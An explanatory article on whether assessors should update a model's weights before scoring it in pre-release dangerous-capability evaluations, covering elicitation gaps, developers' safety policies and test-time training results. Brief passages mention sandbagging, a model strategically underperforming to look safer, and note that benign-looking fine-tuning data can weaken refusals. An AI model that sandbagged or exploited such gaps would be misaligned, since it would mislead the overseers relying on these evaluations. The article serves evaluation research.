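# Updating a model's weights when testing it for dangerous capabilities before release

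## Capability assessments, frozen weights and the ways a model can be adapted

A pre-release capability assessment measures what an AI model could do in hazardous fields, such as biology, chemistry and cyberattack, before the developer lets the public use it. Developers run many of these tests themselves, and government institutes and independent groups run others. Assessors look for hazardous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help cause severe harm, and the results inform the decision whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Assessors usually test a fixed copy of the model. After release, however, users can train some models further, and researchers are working on systems that keep training on the tasks they encounter. This raises the question of whether assessors should also train a model, even briefly, before they score it, and what the score would then mean.

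### What an assessment decides

The simplest test is a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks with agreed marking. Other tests give the model a computer and a goal, such as breaking into a practice network. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. The choice of test can change the result considerably. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 introduction from a Washington think tank, cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which help from mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. A good score for writing a protocol therefore doesn't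 show whether someone could carry it out in a laboratory.

Developers tie test results to decisions through capability thresholds, the levels of hazardous capability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards or rule out release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, assessments check whether a model has any of the capabilities the developer specified in advance, and so inform what the developer does next. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a synthesis from a conference of scientists and officials, describes thresholds as early warnings or red lines, which developers often define through measurable indicators such as test scores. Its example is a model that could substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks, which a developer might treat as an unacceptable risk.

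Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported its tests of Claude Opus 4.8 in a *System Card* (2026). The tests under its safety policy covered chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and the risk that the model would act against its operators' intentions in high-stakes settings. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier of capability beyond the company's most capable model. Such a conclusion depends as much on the reference model, which assessors test for comparison, as on the new model's score.

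The decision depends on whether a score is above or below a threshold, so an underestimate of ten points may be harmless for a model far below the threshold but serious for one just under it. Most of the argument about updating weights concerns models just under the threshold.

### Why assessors test a frozen snapshot

A language model consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training. When training stops, the developer saves a copy of the weights, known as a snapshot or checkpoint. Running the model uses the weights without changing them. Any change made by further training, however small, is a weight update.

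*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard picture, in which a released model carries nothing over from one interaction to the next. Every copy therefore has the same probability of giving each possible answer to a given input, whoever asks and whenever, so one round of tests on a single snapshot can stand for all later users. Testing a snapshot is also practical, because a second assessor can repeat the test on the same file, and two models can be given the same tests under the same conditions. Once assessors start training the model, they have to specify how, with what data and for how long, and two teams that choose differently have measured different things.

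A frozen-model score is the result of a test in which the model's weights do not change, though the assessor may still use prompts, tools and repeated attempts.

### Elicitation and the means of raising a score

Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give on a test. The same snapshot can score very differently depending on how people use it, and CSIS lists prompts, tools, supporting software, time and the user's expertise among the causes. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites an observation by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, that models which fail a task when given a bare question and no tools often succeed with a better set-up. The audit concludes that a capability claim without its elicitation set-up is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

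The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an assessor obtained and the score a capable user could obtain. An assessor can't calculate it from the test result, because the second score is unknown at the time. According to Singapore AISI, the worst behaviour that assessors find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the risk. An assessor can put more effort into elicitation, or estimate the gap and allow for it. METR (2024), an organisation that tests how far AI agents can act on their own, suggested adding a safety margin for dangerous capabilities that later enhancements might unlock. Those enhancements could come from the developer's own continued work or from malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights. To get a rough idea of how large the margin should be, METR built a series of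 agents on versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and measured how much modest extra effort improved their performance.

The easiest way to raise a model's score is to change the prompt, which leaves the weights the same. The assessor writes clearer instructions, adds worked examples before the question, or tells the model to reason for longer.

Tools and scaffolding can extend what a model can do without changing its weights. A tool might be a search engine or a terminal in which the model can run code. Scaffolding is the software that connects the model to its tools, keeps its notes, feeds results back to it and may divide a job among several copies of it. For example, a model that cannot reliably multiply long numbers may do it perfectly with a calculator.

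Repeated sampling makes use of the variation in a model's answers from one run to the next. In best-of-N, the assessor draws N answers from the frozen model and keeps the best one. This also leaves the weights unchanged, but it requires a way to recognise the best answer, often a verifier, which is an automatic check of whether, or how well, an attempt succeeded. Running an exploit more or less shows whether it works, but a plan for a biology experiment has no such easy check, so best-of-N is much less useful there to an attacker who cannot judge the plans.

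Supervised fine-tuning is the first of these methods that changes the weights. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, typically on a much smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example questions with good answers, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources this takes. It keeps the original weight matrix fixed and trains only two thin matrices, whose product the model adds to the original when it runs, so the weights it effectively uses do change. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, two thin matrices of width 16 hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original.

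Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but the trainer does not need to supply good answers. The model makes attempts, a verifier or some other judge scores them, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. This suits tasks where success is easy to check and hard to demonstrate, as is true of much hacking. However, the model must sometimes succeed, or at least make partial progress, for there to be anything to reward.

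Assessors can apply either method to a whole field or to a single problem. In domain fine-tuning, they train the model once on examples from a field and then test it on other tasks from that field. Those test tasks must be held out (kept out of all training), or the score will partly measure memory. In a per-task update, also known as test-time training, assessors deliberately train the model on the test task it is about to answer, without giving it the solution, and the model then answers with the changed weights.

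Repeated sampling produces a frozen-model score, while fine-tuning produces an updated score (the result of a test taken after weight updates within a stated budget). This distinction does not depend on how much computing power a method uses. Ten thousand long attempts by a frozen model can easily use more than a short LoRA run.

### Learning after release

An assessor can adapt a system on purpose, but a deployed system may also change in ordinary use. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort these possible changes into four levels. They use an internal state *z* to represent everything that past experience has left in a system, from earlier messages to altered weights. The system's answer to an input *x* is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on both *z* and *x*.

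At the lowest level, the system is frozen, so *z* keeps its starting value and the distribution of answers depends on *x* alone. The next level is in-context learning, in which information builds up during a conversation and disappears when it ends, as in current chat applications. In storage-based learning, the system writes to an external store, such as a chatbot's memory feature or a file of notes, and reads from it in later sessions. In parameter-based learning, the system's own parameters change in response to what it encounters after release, and the changes persist. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard in-context learning and memory as already in wide use, and modifying weights after deployment as a research topic. A single system can combine several levels.

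Their definition of "frozen" is stricter than the usual one. A chatbot with a memory feature is not frozen in their sense, even though its weights never change. A score for a model that is frozen in the usual sense could come from any level below the parameter-based one.

They also distinguish continual learning, which is continuous and autonomous, from user-initiated fine-tuning, in which a customer or an attacker deliberately trains a released model on chosen data as a one-off act. For hazardous capabilities, the fine-tuning they exclude is at least as pressing, because a person who wants a model to be better at something dangerous has good reason to train it deliberately. A single update before release can imitate an attacker's fine-tuning fairly directly, but it imitates months of drift much less well. For drift, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating trajectories of behaviour over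 time.

### The modified snapshots that developers already test

According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, assessors currently test the snapshot that the developer means to release, as well as various fine-tuned snapshots and snapshots from before the safety training. The best-known variant is the helpful-only model, which is not trained to refuse and so tries to answer whatever the user asks.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 show why evaluators use a helpful-only version. In July 2026 the company reported that the released version refused the tasks in its test of harmful influence campaigns, which reveals almost nothing about the model's ability. The helpful-only version attempted them, but remained well below the level it would need to run such an operation autonomously. By September the same kind of test had become harder to interpret. The helpful-only variant of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored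 within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed unable to measure higher levels of ability and used simulated people as targets.

Developers sometimes test several snapshots of one model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of a check for deliberate underperformance. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot.

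All of this is compatible with frozen-model scoring, since the weights of each snapshot stay fixed during the test. Removing refusals mostly exposes what a model can already do, and isn't meant to make it better at virology or hacking. The open question concerns updates that raise ability, which are poorly documented. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, quotes one developer's policy that does include fine-tuning "to improve performance on the capability being evaluated", with resources scaled to those of the likely attackers. The graders gave the policy 75% on this criterion and noted that it could have specified, for example, how much computing power the fine-tuning would use. Published results give even less detail about elicitation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared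 the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 against a reporting checklist and found that none fully described its elicitation procedures, so readers would struggle to tell how hard anyone had tried to raise the scores, by training or otherwise.

The industry accepts that further training can make earlier results out of date, at least for tests of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes tests of a model's maximal capability from tests of the harmful ability that remains once safeguards are in place. It recommends repeating the safeguard tests whenever the developer fine-tunes the model further or adds a tool.

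### One task, scored four ways

In an invented example, an assessor gives a model a small practice program with a security flaw, which the model must exploit to recover a hidden string of characters. A verifier checks the string and records how many of four intermediate steps the model completed. The assessor has kept the program out of all earlier training.

With prompting alone, the assessor writes careful instructions and allows the model one attempt. Over many repetitions, 2% of attempts succeed, so the frozen-model score is 2%.

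In best-of-N, the assessor draws 50 attempts from the same frozen model, and the verifier picks out a success if there is one. The attempts are independent and each has a 2% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. This is still a frozen-model score because the weights don't change between attempts.

For domain fine-tuning, the assessor trains the model on 300 other practice programs and then tests it again on the held-out program, where a single attempt now succeeds 20% of the time. This is an updated score, and its budget includes the 300 programs, the computing power and the labour of collecting the data.

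For the per-task update, the assessor goes back to the original snapshot. The model makes 50 attempts at this one program, and reinforcement learning updates the weights to make attempts like those that completed more of the four steps more likely. The model then gives one final answer, which is right 30% of the time. The assessor discards the update before the next task.

The update used 50 attempts, so the 30% success rate after training should be compared with the frozen model's chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. At 2% per attempt with prompting alone, that chance is 64%, so on these figures the assessor would have done better not to train. If the frozen model had succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, its chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 5%, and a final answer that was right 30% of the time would show a real gain from changing the weights.

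## Who could update the weights after release, and what the score is meant to bound

In the invented example, training beat repeated sampling only when the frozen model almost never succeeded. Even then, the higher score should influence a release decision only if somebody could obtain it once the model is out. The case for letting assessors update the weights rests on four premises:

1. The score from a pre-release assessment should approximate what people can do with the model after release.
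2. Some of those people, or the deployed system itself, can update the weights.
3. Updates raise scores on hazardous tasks beyond what prompts, tools and repeated attempts achieve with frozen weights.
4. Assessors can reproduce such updates at an acceptable cost.

If all four hold, a frozen-model score understates the danger, and assessors should train the model before they score it. Experiments can test whether updates raise hazardous scores and measure what they cost. Deciding what a score should approximate means choosing the purpose of testing, and who can update the weights depends mostly on how the developer releases the model. If nobody can update the weights, a score from an updated model may be accurate but describe something that won't happen. A developer who acted on it could needlessly hold back a useful model.

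### What the score should approximate

When elicitation is judged against what an attacker could do, assessors estimate the score the model would reach after about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would give it, including fine-tuning, better prompts and extra computing power at run time. Weight updates are therefore included by default, and an assessor who leaves them out has to explain why the attacker couldn't use them. This standard also gives assessors a point at which to stop, which they need because a little more work nearly always raises the score.

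According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, its evaluations should approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. A threat model describes who might cause harm and how, and the people it describes differ between thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry concerns novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who could create known threats with the model's help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for novel weapons that concerns well-resourced teams, for example a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Such a team could hire someone to fine-tune a model. Most novices couldn't fine-tune one themselves, but if the weights were public they could download a version that somebody else had fine-tuned. A claim about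 what people can do with the model is therefore of little use unless the assessor specifies which people, and what they can get from others.

The opposing view is that a test should describe the product as released. Customers will use that version, with its refusals, monitoring and usage limits, and it is the only version the developer can vouch for. On this view, someone who trains a model to hack has supplied part of the ability.

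For some risks this view seems right. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public account of how the company meets Californian and European rules, argues that monitoring after deployment deals with many manipulation risks better than model evaluations beforehand.

As a rule for capability thresholds, though, testing the product as shipped is circular. The threshold is used to decide whether the product needs strong refusals and monitoring, so a test that already includes them can't inform that decision. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company first assesses what a model might contribute to a risk "without appropriate mitigations", then judges how far the mitigations reduce it, and tests of the shipped product belong to the second step.

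Keeping the weights on the developer's own servers is arguably a mitigation too. If so, an assessment without mitigations should assume that attackers have the weights, just as it assumes that the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI instead treats access as a fact about the release, and its policy is to tailor elicitation to "the level of expected access". OpenAI's reading makes more sense for decisions about what customers may do with a model, because customers of a closed model can't train it as they please. It is much less convincing for decisions about how well to guard the weights, since those decisions depend on what a thief could do with them.

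### A ceiling on attackers and a floor under ability

According to *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, a capability evaluation sets an upper bound on how particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The assessor chooses the measure, builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, elicits the best performance on the proxy and extrapolates from that result.

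An assessor can't watch every possible attacker use the model, so in the elicitation step a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, stands in for them. Redwood Research calls this substitute a bounding adversary. It must be at least as dangerous as the attackers it replaces, so that its best result is a ceiling on what they could achieve. For human attackers, checking this mostly means comparing labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and are probably better at the work. The comparison has to cover methods too. If the terrorists could fine-tune the model and the contractors didn't, the contractors' result is no longer a ceiling.

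Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat the same kind of testing as a source of lower bounds. Their model places danger on a single scale. A system has a true level *d*, and the estimate *e* is the highest level at which any test detects danger. Tests aimed above *d* always fail, so the estimate can't exceed the truth. How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity *r*(*u*), roughly the rate at which the tests pick up danger around level *u*:

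P(*e* ≤ *x*) = exp(−∫ₓᵈ *r*(*u*) d*u*)

With constant sensitivity, the right-hand side becomes exp(−*r*(*d* − *x*)). Suppose, for example, that a system's true level is 6 and the policy threshold is 5. The probability that the tests reveal that the system has passed the threshold is then 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%, if *r* = 0.5, and about 86% if *r* = 2.

But the true level belongs to a particular version of the system. Suppose the frozen model is at 6, an attacker's fine-tuned version would be at 8, and the threshold is now 7. Tests of the frozen model cannot detect that the attacker's version would exceed the threshold, no matter how sensitive they are, because adding tests only brings the estimate closer to 6. Only updating the weights, or adding a margin for updates, can account for the difference between 6 and 8.

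Updating the weights matters mostly when a model falls short of a capability threshold. A success shows that the model can do at least that much, whoever obtained it, so if a frozen model crosses the threshold, further training adds nothing to the decision about that threshold. A failure supports a ceiling on the model's capability only if the testers were a good stand-in for the attackers, so the developer has to ask whether somebody else could train the model to cross the threshold.

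### Who can change the weights

When a developer publishes the weights, the premise that people can update them fully holds, because anyone with suitable hardware can train the model without supervision. But a ceiling on the model's dangerous capabilities becomes very hard to establish. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could produce a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community". Methods of training and scaffolding may improve greatly after release, and the developer can't recall the files.

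Redwood Research also argues that a red team can stay competitive with a lone attacker, because he lacks the skills of the whole community and the red team can read the same published research. This holds if the two work at the same time, and Redwood Research makes the argument for stationary deployments, in which the model and its environment stay fixed. An assessor who tests before an open release knows only the methods that exist then, while an attacker two years later will have two more years of methods and perhaps a ready-made fine-tuned version to download. For open weights, assessors need an updated score, and they also need to allow for updates that nobody has thought of yet.

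Some developers keep the weights but let customers fine-tune the model through an interface. The customer supplies the training examples, and the developer runs the training and keeps the updated weights. The developer can screen the examples, refuse the job, test the new version and monitor how the customer uses it. This supervision is imperfect, since even training data that looks harmless can weaken a model's refusals, and training in a legitimate field such as software testing might carry over to a hazardous one. Customers can still update the weights, but in fewer ways than with open weights, because they can use only the training methods on offer. Testers who want to represent such customers fairly would submit data through the same interface, with the screening switched on. OpenAI treats enabling fine-tuning as a change in deployment conditions, and its policy calls for a new assessment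 if the change means that existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply.

Users of a closed model can send requests and receive answers, but they cannot change its weights. A frozen-model score should include everything they can do to raise its performance. Assessors who fine-tune a closed model therefore need a justification other than the risk that these users will update the weights.

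Redwood Research separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation is meant to bound what people could do by modifying the model or interacting with it. Generalization-bounding elicitation is meant to bound what the model might do if inputs in deployment bring out behaviour that the tests did not. For instance, a model might sandbag, which means strategically underperforming to look safer than it is. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task may remove that habit, and this is a reason to do it even if nobody outside the developer can access the weights. It requires a different kind of update, though, because the aim is to recover what the model can already do, not to imitate an attacker who improves it.

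The developer of a closed model also updates the weights whenever it trains a new version. Google DeepMind checks for material changes in capability after a round of post-training (the training that follows a model's initial large-scale training). It carries out another full assessment before external release if a version has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the case for accepting the risk. Assessors can test the updated model directly, so they don't have to imitate how someone else might update the weights.

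A system that learns in use updates its own weights after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues regarded such systems as a research topic, so the details are guesswork, but two possible designs would differ considerably. If each customer has a private copy that learns only from that customer's sessions, somebody who spends a month on hacking exercises is in effect fine-tuning the model without submitting a dataset for review. If everyone's sessions feed one shared model, a single user has less influence, but whatever the model learns reaches all the other users. In both designs the developer could run the updates on its own servers, where it can log, limit and undo them. For deployments that change, Redwood Research proposes rerunning the evaluations at intervals and responding if the model has become more dangerous, but this works only while the model stays on the developer's servers.

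Finally, somebody might steal the weights of a closed model and then train it as freely as anyone who downloads an open one. Theft may never happen, and fewer people would get the model than if it were open. But a group that can break into a well-defended AI company can probably also manage a fine-tuning run.

Anthropic considers theft of the weights in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to meet unilaterally. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it wants developers to argue that neither use of the product nor theft of the weights makes individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could help with novel weapons, it wants the argument to cover well-resourced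 attackers too, and it lists "stolen or modified model weights" among the routes to harm. That would probably require security close to the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, a US research institute. For models that could automate AI research, it wants the argument to also cover malicious employees, including the chance that one modifies a model without permission.

A developer that keeps its model closed may therefore need two scores for the same hazardous capability. The frozen-model score, obtained with good prompts and tools, estimates what customers could do, and helps the developer decide on refusals, monitoring and who gets an account. The updated-model score estimates what someone who stole the weights could do, and helps the developer decide how much to spend on protecting them. Using the updated-model score for both purposes would restrict customers because of an ability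 they can't access, while using only the frozen-model score might leave the weights underprotected.

### What developers' policies say about fine-tuning

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of companies' published policies, lists capability elicitation in seven of them and accountability provisions in twelve. A company can commit to elicitation without mentioning training, and the largest developers differ on whether they mention it.

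OpenAI ties fine-tuning to the form of release. Its standard approach is to test with the strongest system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolding then available. It tailors this approach to the access it expects, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released", as it did before publishing its open-weight gpt-oss models. The rule works well for open and closed releases. A fine-tuning interface falls between the two, and OpenAI's example doesn't settle how much training such an interface would call for. The rule works badly for theft, because the access a developer expects doesn't include someone stealing the weights.

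OpenAI was once more general about this. In the beta version of the framework, it gave as one reason for its choice of risk categories that fine-tuning or other domain-specific enhancements may better elicit a model's capabilities. When the second version appeared in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. The new text partly supports his complaint. OpenAI kept fine-tuning for models whose weights are released. But a footnote states that models which OpenAI itself fine-tunes, distils (trains on another model's outputs) or compresses from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. However, a small increase could take a model from just under the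 threshold to over it, and there would be no reason to believe in that increase until someone had measured it.

The 2025 wording may change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyber capability.

Google DeepMind's commitment is broader and vaguer. The company seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems people will probably build with a model. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model. Fine-tuning would fit under "other augmentations", but the company doesn't name it there, so the commitment doesn't show whether a given assessment included it.

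Google accepts that other actors may put significantly more effort into elicitation than its own assessors do, and concludes that evaluations should be conservative. It makes an exception for automating AI research, where it doesn't expect any other group to try significantly harder than it does. It may therefore use its own progress in speeding up that research as evidence, alongside evaluations. In Redwood Research's terms, the company is its own bounding adversary, which is plausible for AI research but wouldn't be for bioterrorism.

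Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it recommends that developers make a strong case for safety instead. That case has to cover theft and, at the higher thresholds, modified weights, so it is hard to see how a developer could make it without estimating what a thief would gain from training the model. The obvious evidence is the model's score after its weights have been updated. A developer could also argue that its security makes theft too unlikely to matter, in which case the score would be less important.

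The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also its public summary of its safety and security framework under the code. In it, OpenAI treats any one-off elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, and says that it applies safety margins when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It attributes the uncertainty to progress in "model scaffolding and elicitation techniques" and doesn't mention fine-tuning at that point. OpenAI considers how a model will be released later, when it chooses safeguards. In the *Preparedness Framework*, the form of release already affects how hard testers try to elicit capabilities. When the form of release is considered matters for a model about to go out with open weights, because a test without fine-tuning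 could place it below the threshold that would have called for the safeguards.

### Astra and the option of assuming the worst

A developer can reach a decision without settling what training would add, as OpenAI did with Astra in 2026. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra did well enough in preliminary evaluations in August that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI hadn't classified the model as Critical, but it was already working under tighter controls, including isolated testing environments and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. It had also paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and it planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities before deployment.

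OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model met the threshold. It says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model", so a frozen model with good tools can qualify. Once one has, nobody needs to fine-tune it to justify the strictest safeguards.

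The August position is the more useful precedent for a model that scores below the threshold when tested with frozen weights. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule the crossing out, even without direct evidence. An assessor who can't say what an attacker's fine-tuning would achieve could do the same and save the cost of the training run. But if the model would in fact have stayed below the threshold, the developer would be adding unnecessary safeguards and making the model less useful to legitimate customers. If assessors applied the rule to every model that might conceivably improve with training, they would treat nearly all of them as crossing the threshold. The rule makes most sense when the frozen score is already close to the threshold and the weights will stay on the developer's servers, where the company can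 relax the safeguards later if better tests show that they weren't needed.

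## Training on the single test task: how it works and what it adds

A developer that assumes the worst about a model can skip the training run, but it won't learn how much training would have added. The third premise is that weight updates raise scores beyond what prompts, tools and repeated attempts achieve with frozen weights. A per-task update is the most favorable test of that premise, because all the training goes into the one problem that the assessor will score. The most detailed evidence comes from outside safety testing. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on one problem at a time in mathematics, programming and data analysis, and on most of the problems it found a better solution than any published one. They call the method TTT-Discover, where TTT stands for test-time training.

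### One training run, step by step

A run needs a written description of the problem and a program that scores any proposed solution. One problem was to write a GPU kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, that carries out a matrix operation from the protein-folding system AlphaFold. The scoring program checked that the kernel gave correct results and then timed it. Faster kernels earned higher rewards, and incorrect ones earned zero.

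The model is OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. At each step it writes 512 attempts, in eight groups of 64. All the attempts in a group start from the same earlier solution, which the software picks from a store of everything the run has produced so far. The store initially holds random constructions in the mathematics runs, unoptimised kernels in the kernel runs, and a standard program for cleaning noisy gene data in the data-analysis run. For one programming contest, the run starts with a program that another AI system wrote, and for the other it starts from scratch.

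The scoring program runs the 512 attempts and adds them to the store with their rewards. One gradient step, a small change to the weights in the direction that most improves the training objective, then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The update changes only LoRA matrices of width 32. The updated model writes the next 512 attempts, and the cycle repeats 50 times. At the end, the software returns the best solution found at any step, and the final weights are no longer needed.

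The software chooses its starting solutions by giving each stored solution *s* a score:

Q(*s*) + *c* · P(*s*) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(*s*))

Q(*s*) is the best reward any attempt starting from *s* has earned, or the reward of *s* itself if no attempt has started there yet. P(*s*) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the store. T counts all the starts so far, n(*s*) counts those from *s* or its descendants, and *c* sets the weight of the second term. A solution that has been a starting point many times has a large n(*s*), which lowers its score, so the software picks promising solutions it has used less.

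Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran the training on Tinker, a commercial service that trains open models for remote customers. They estimate that each run cost about $500, assuming some 16,000 generated tokens per attempt and roughly 410 million in total. This is cheap for one problem, but the cost adds up quickly if an assessor trains on every task in a test suite.

### An objective that favours the best attempt

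Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward. This makes sense for a model that will answer many questions, but here a single excellent kernel is worth more than 512 decent ones. TTT-Discover therefore maximises a different quantity:

J(θ) = Eₛ[ log Eₐ[ exp(β(*s*) · R(*s*, *a*)) ] ]

In this formula, θ is the model's weights and E is an average. The outer average is over starting solutions *s* that the software draws from the store. The inner average is over attempts *a* that the model, with weights θ, writes when it starts from *s*. R(*s*, *a*) is the reward for the attempt. The positive number β(*s*) controls how much more high rewards count than low ones. When β is close to zero, maximising J amounts to maximising the average reward. As β grows, the value depends increasingly on the best attempt.

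Suppose one version of the model always earns a reward of 0.5, while another earns 1 in one attempt out of a hundred and 0 otherwise. Their average rewards are 0.5 and 0.01. With β = 2, the quantity inside the outer average is 1 for the steady version and about 0.06 for the erratic one, so training would still favour the steady version. With β = 10, the values are 5 and about 5.4, so training would favour the erratic version.

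In the gradient step, each attempt gets a weight equal to exp(βR) divided by the average of exp(βR) over the attempts. The update makes attempts with a weight above 1 more likely and the others less likely, and a penalty keeps the updated model from moving too far from the original. With a fixed β, training became unstable if β was too large early on, and the differences between attempts almost vanished if it was too small later. The software therefore sets β separately for each group, so that the weights are about as concentrated as if half of the 64 attempts shared the total weight equally.

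If all 64 attempts earn the same reward, each has a weight of exactly 1, and the rewards don't affect the direction of the update. This rarely matters when the reward is based on running time, but it matters a great deal for pass/fail tests.

### What the updated model achieved

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the trained model with a frozen copy given the same number of attempts. Training used 50 steps of 512 attempts each, or 25,600 in total, so they drew 25,600 independent attempts from the frozen model and kept the best. The training run also needed compute for its gradient steps, which the frozen model did not.

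| Problem | Frozen, best of 25,600 | Updated | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold kernel on an H100 processor (microseconds, lower is better) | 5,390 | 1,161 | 1,371 |
| DeepSeek kernel on an MI300X processor (microseconds, lower is better) | 2,286 | 1,669 | 1,654 |
| Erdős minimum overlap bound (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380876 | 0.380924 |
| First autocorrelation bound (lower is better) | 1.51004 | 1.50287 | 1.50314 |
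| Second autocorrelation bound (higher is better) | 0.9344 | 0.9591 | 0.9610 |
| Fishing-net programming contest (points) | 554,171 | 567,062 | 566,997 |
| Production-planning programming contest (millions of points) | 772.4 | 848.4 | 848.4 |
| Cleaning noisy gene-activity data (score, higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The gains are uneven. On the H100 processor, the updated model's kernel ran 4.6 times as fast as the frozen model's best and beat the best human entry in the competition, which took 1,371 microseconds. It also beat the human entries on three other processors, although the scoring program had timed kernels only on the H100. On the DeepSeek kernel, training brought the model only about level with the best human.

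The Erdős problem is to find how evenly the differences between two sets of numbers can be spread, and mathematicians have been tightening the bound since 1955. Training improved the frozen model's result by 0.00003. The frozen model had already beaten the earlier record, so an assessor whose threshold was "sets a new record" would have reached the same verdict without training. On the second autocorrelation inequality, a related problem about how sharply a function can overlap with itself, training improved the result considerably, but it still fell short of the record.

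Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they attempted, which makes it less likely that they published only the successes. But they chose the problems, and all of the problems give a graded score for each attempt.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

TTT-Discover differs from the frozen baseline in two ways. It changes the weights, and it lets new attempts build on old ones. The second change needs no training. The researchers separated the effects of the two changes on the H100 kernel. The running times below, in microseconds, come from their own timing set-up, so they differ slightly from the official ones.

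| | Every attempt starts afresh | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Updated weights | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training without reusing earlier attempts cut the time by only about 1.5%, while reuse without training cut it by 61%. Adding training to reuse cut the time by a further 42%. Weight updates therefore helped a lot here, but only when combined with good search, and most of the drop from 5,390 to 1,161 microseconds was achievable without them.

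The training objective also affected the results. When the team kept the reuse but trained for the average reward, the best kernel took 1,986 microseconds, hardly faster than the best from frozen weights with reuse. With a constant β, it took 1,484 microseconds. Each figure comes from the single best kernel found on one problem, and one lucky attempt can change it, so the order of the results is probably more reliable than their exact sizes.

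An assessor who compares an updated model only with independent sampling will credit training with gains that a frozen model could have made through better search. On the gene-data problem, the updated model scored 0.71 and independent sampling scored 0.62, but OpenEvolve, a frozen-model search that feeds good programs back into the prompt, scored 0.70 with the same sampling budget.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, kept TTT-Discover's search but replaced the training with written notes. The frozen model periodically wrote down lessons from failed programs and ideas from successful ones, and the software put the relevant notes into later prompts. With gpt-oss-120b, this method reached 0.380862 on the Erdős bound, 1.502745 on the first autocorrelation bound and 0.960784 on the second, all slightly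 better than the published results with training. In their efficiency comparison, it also used 83–85% less computation than training.

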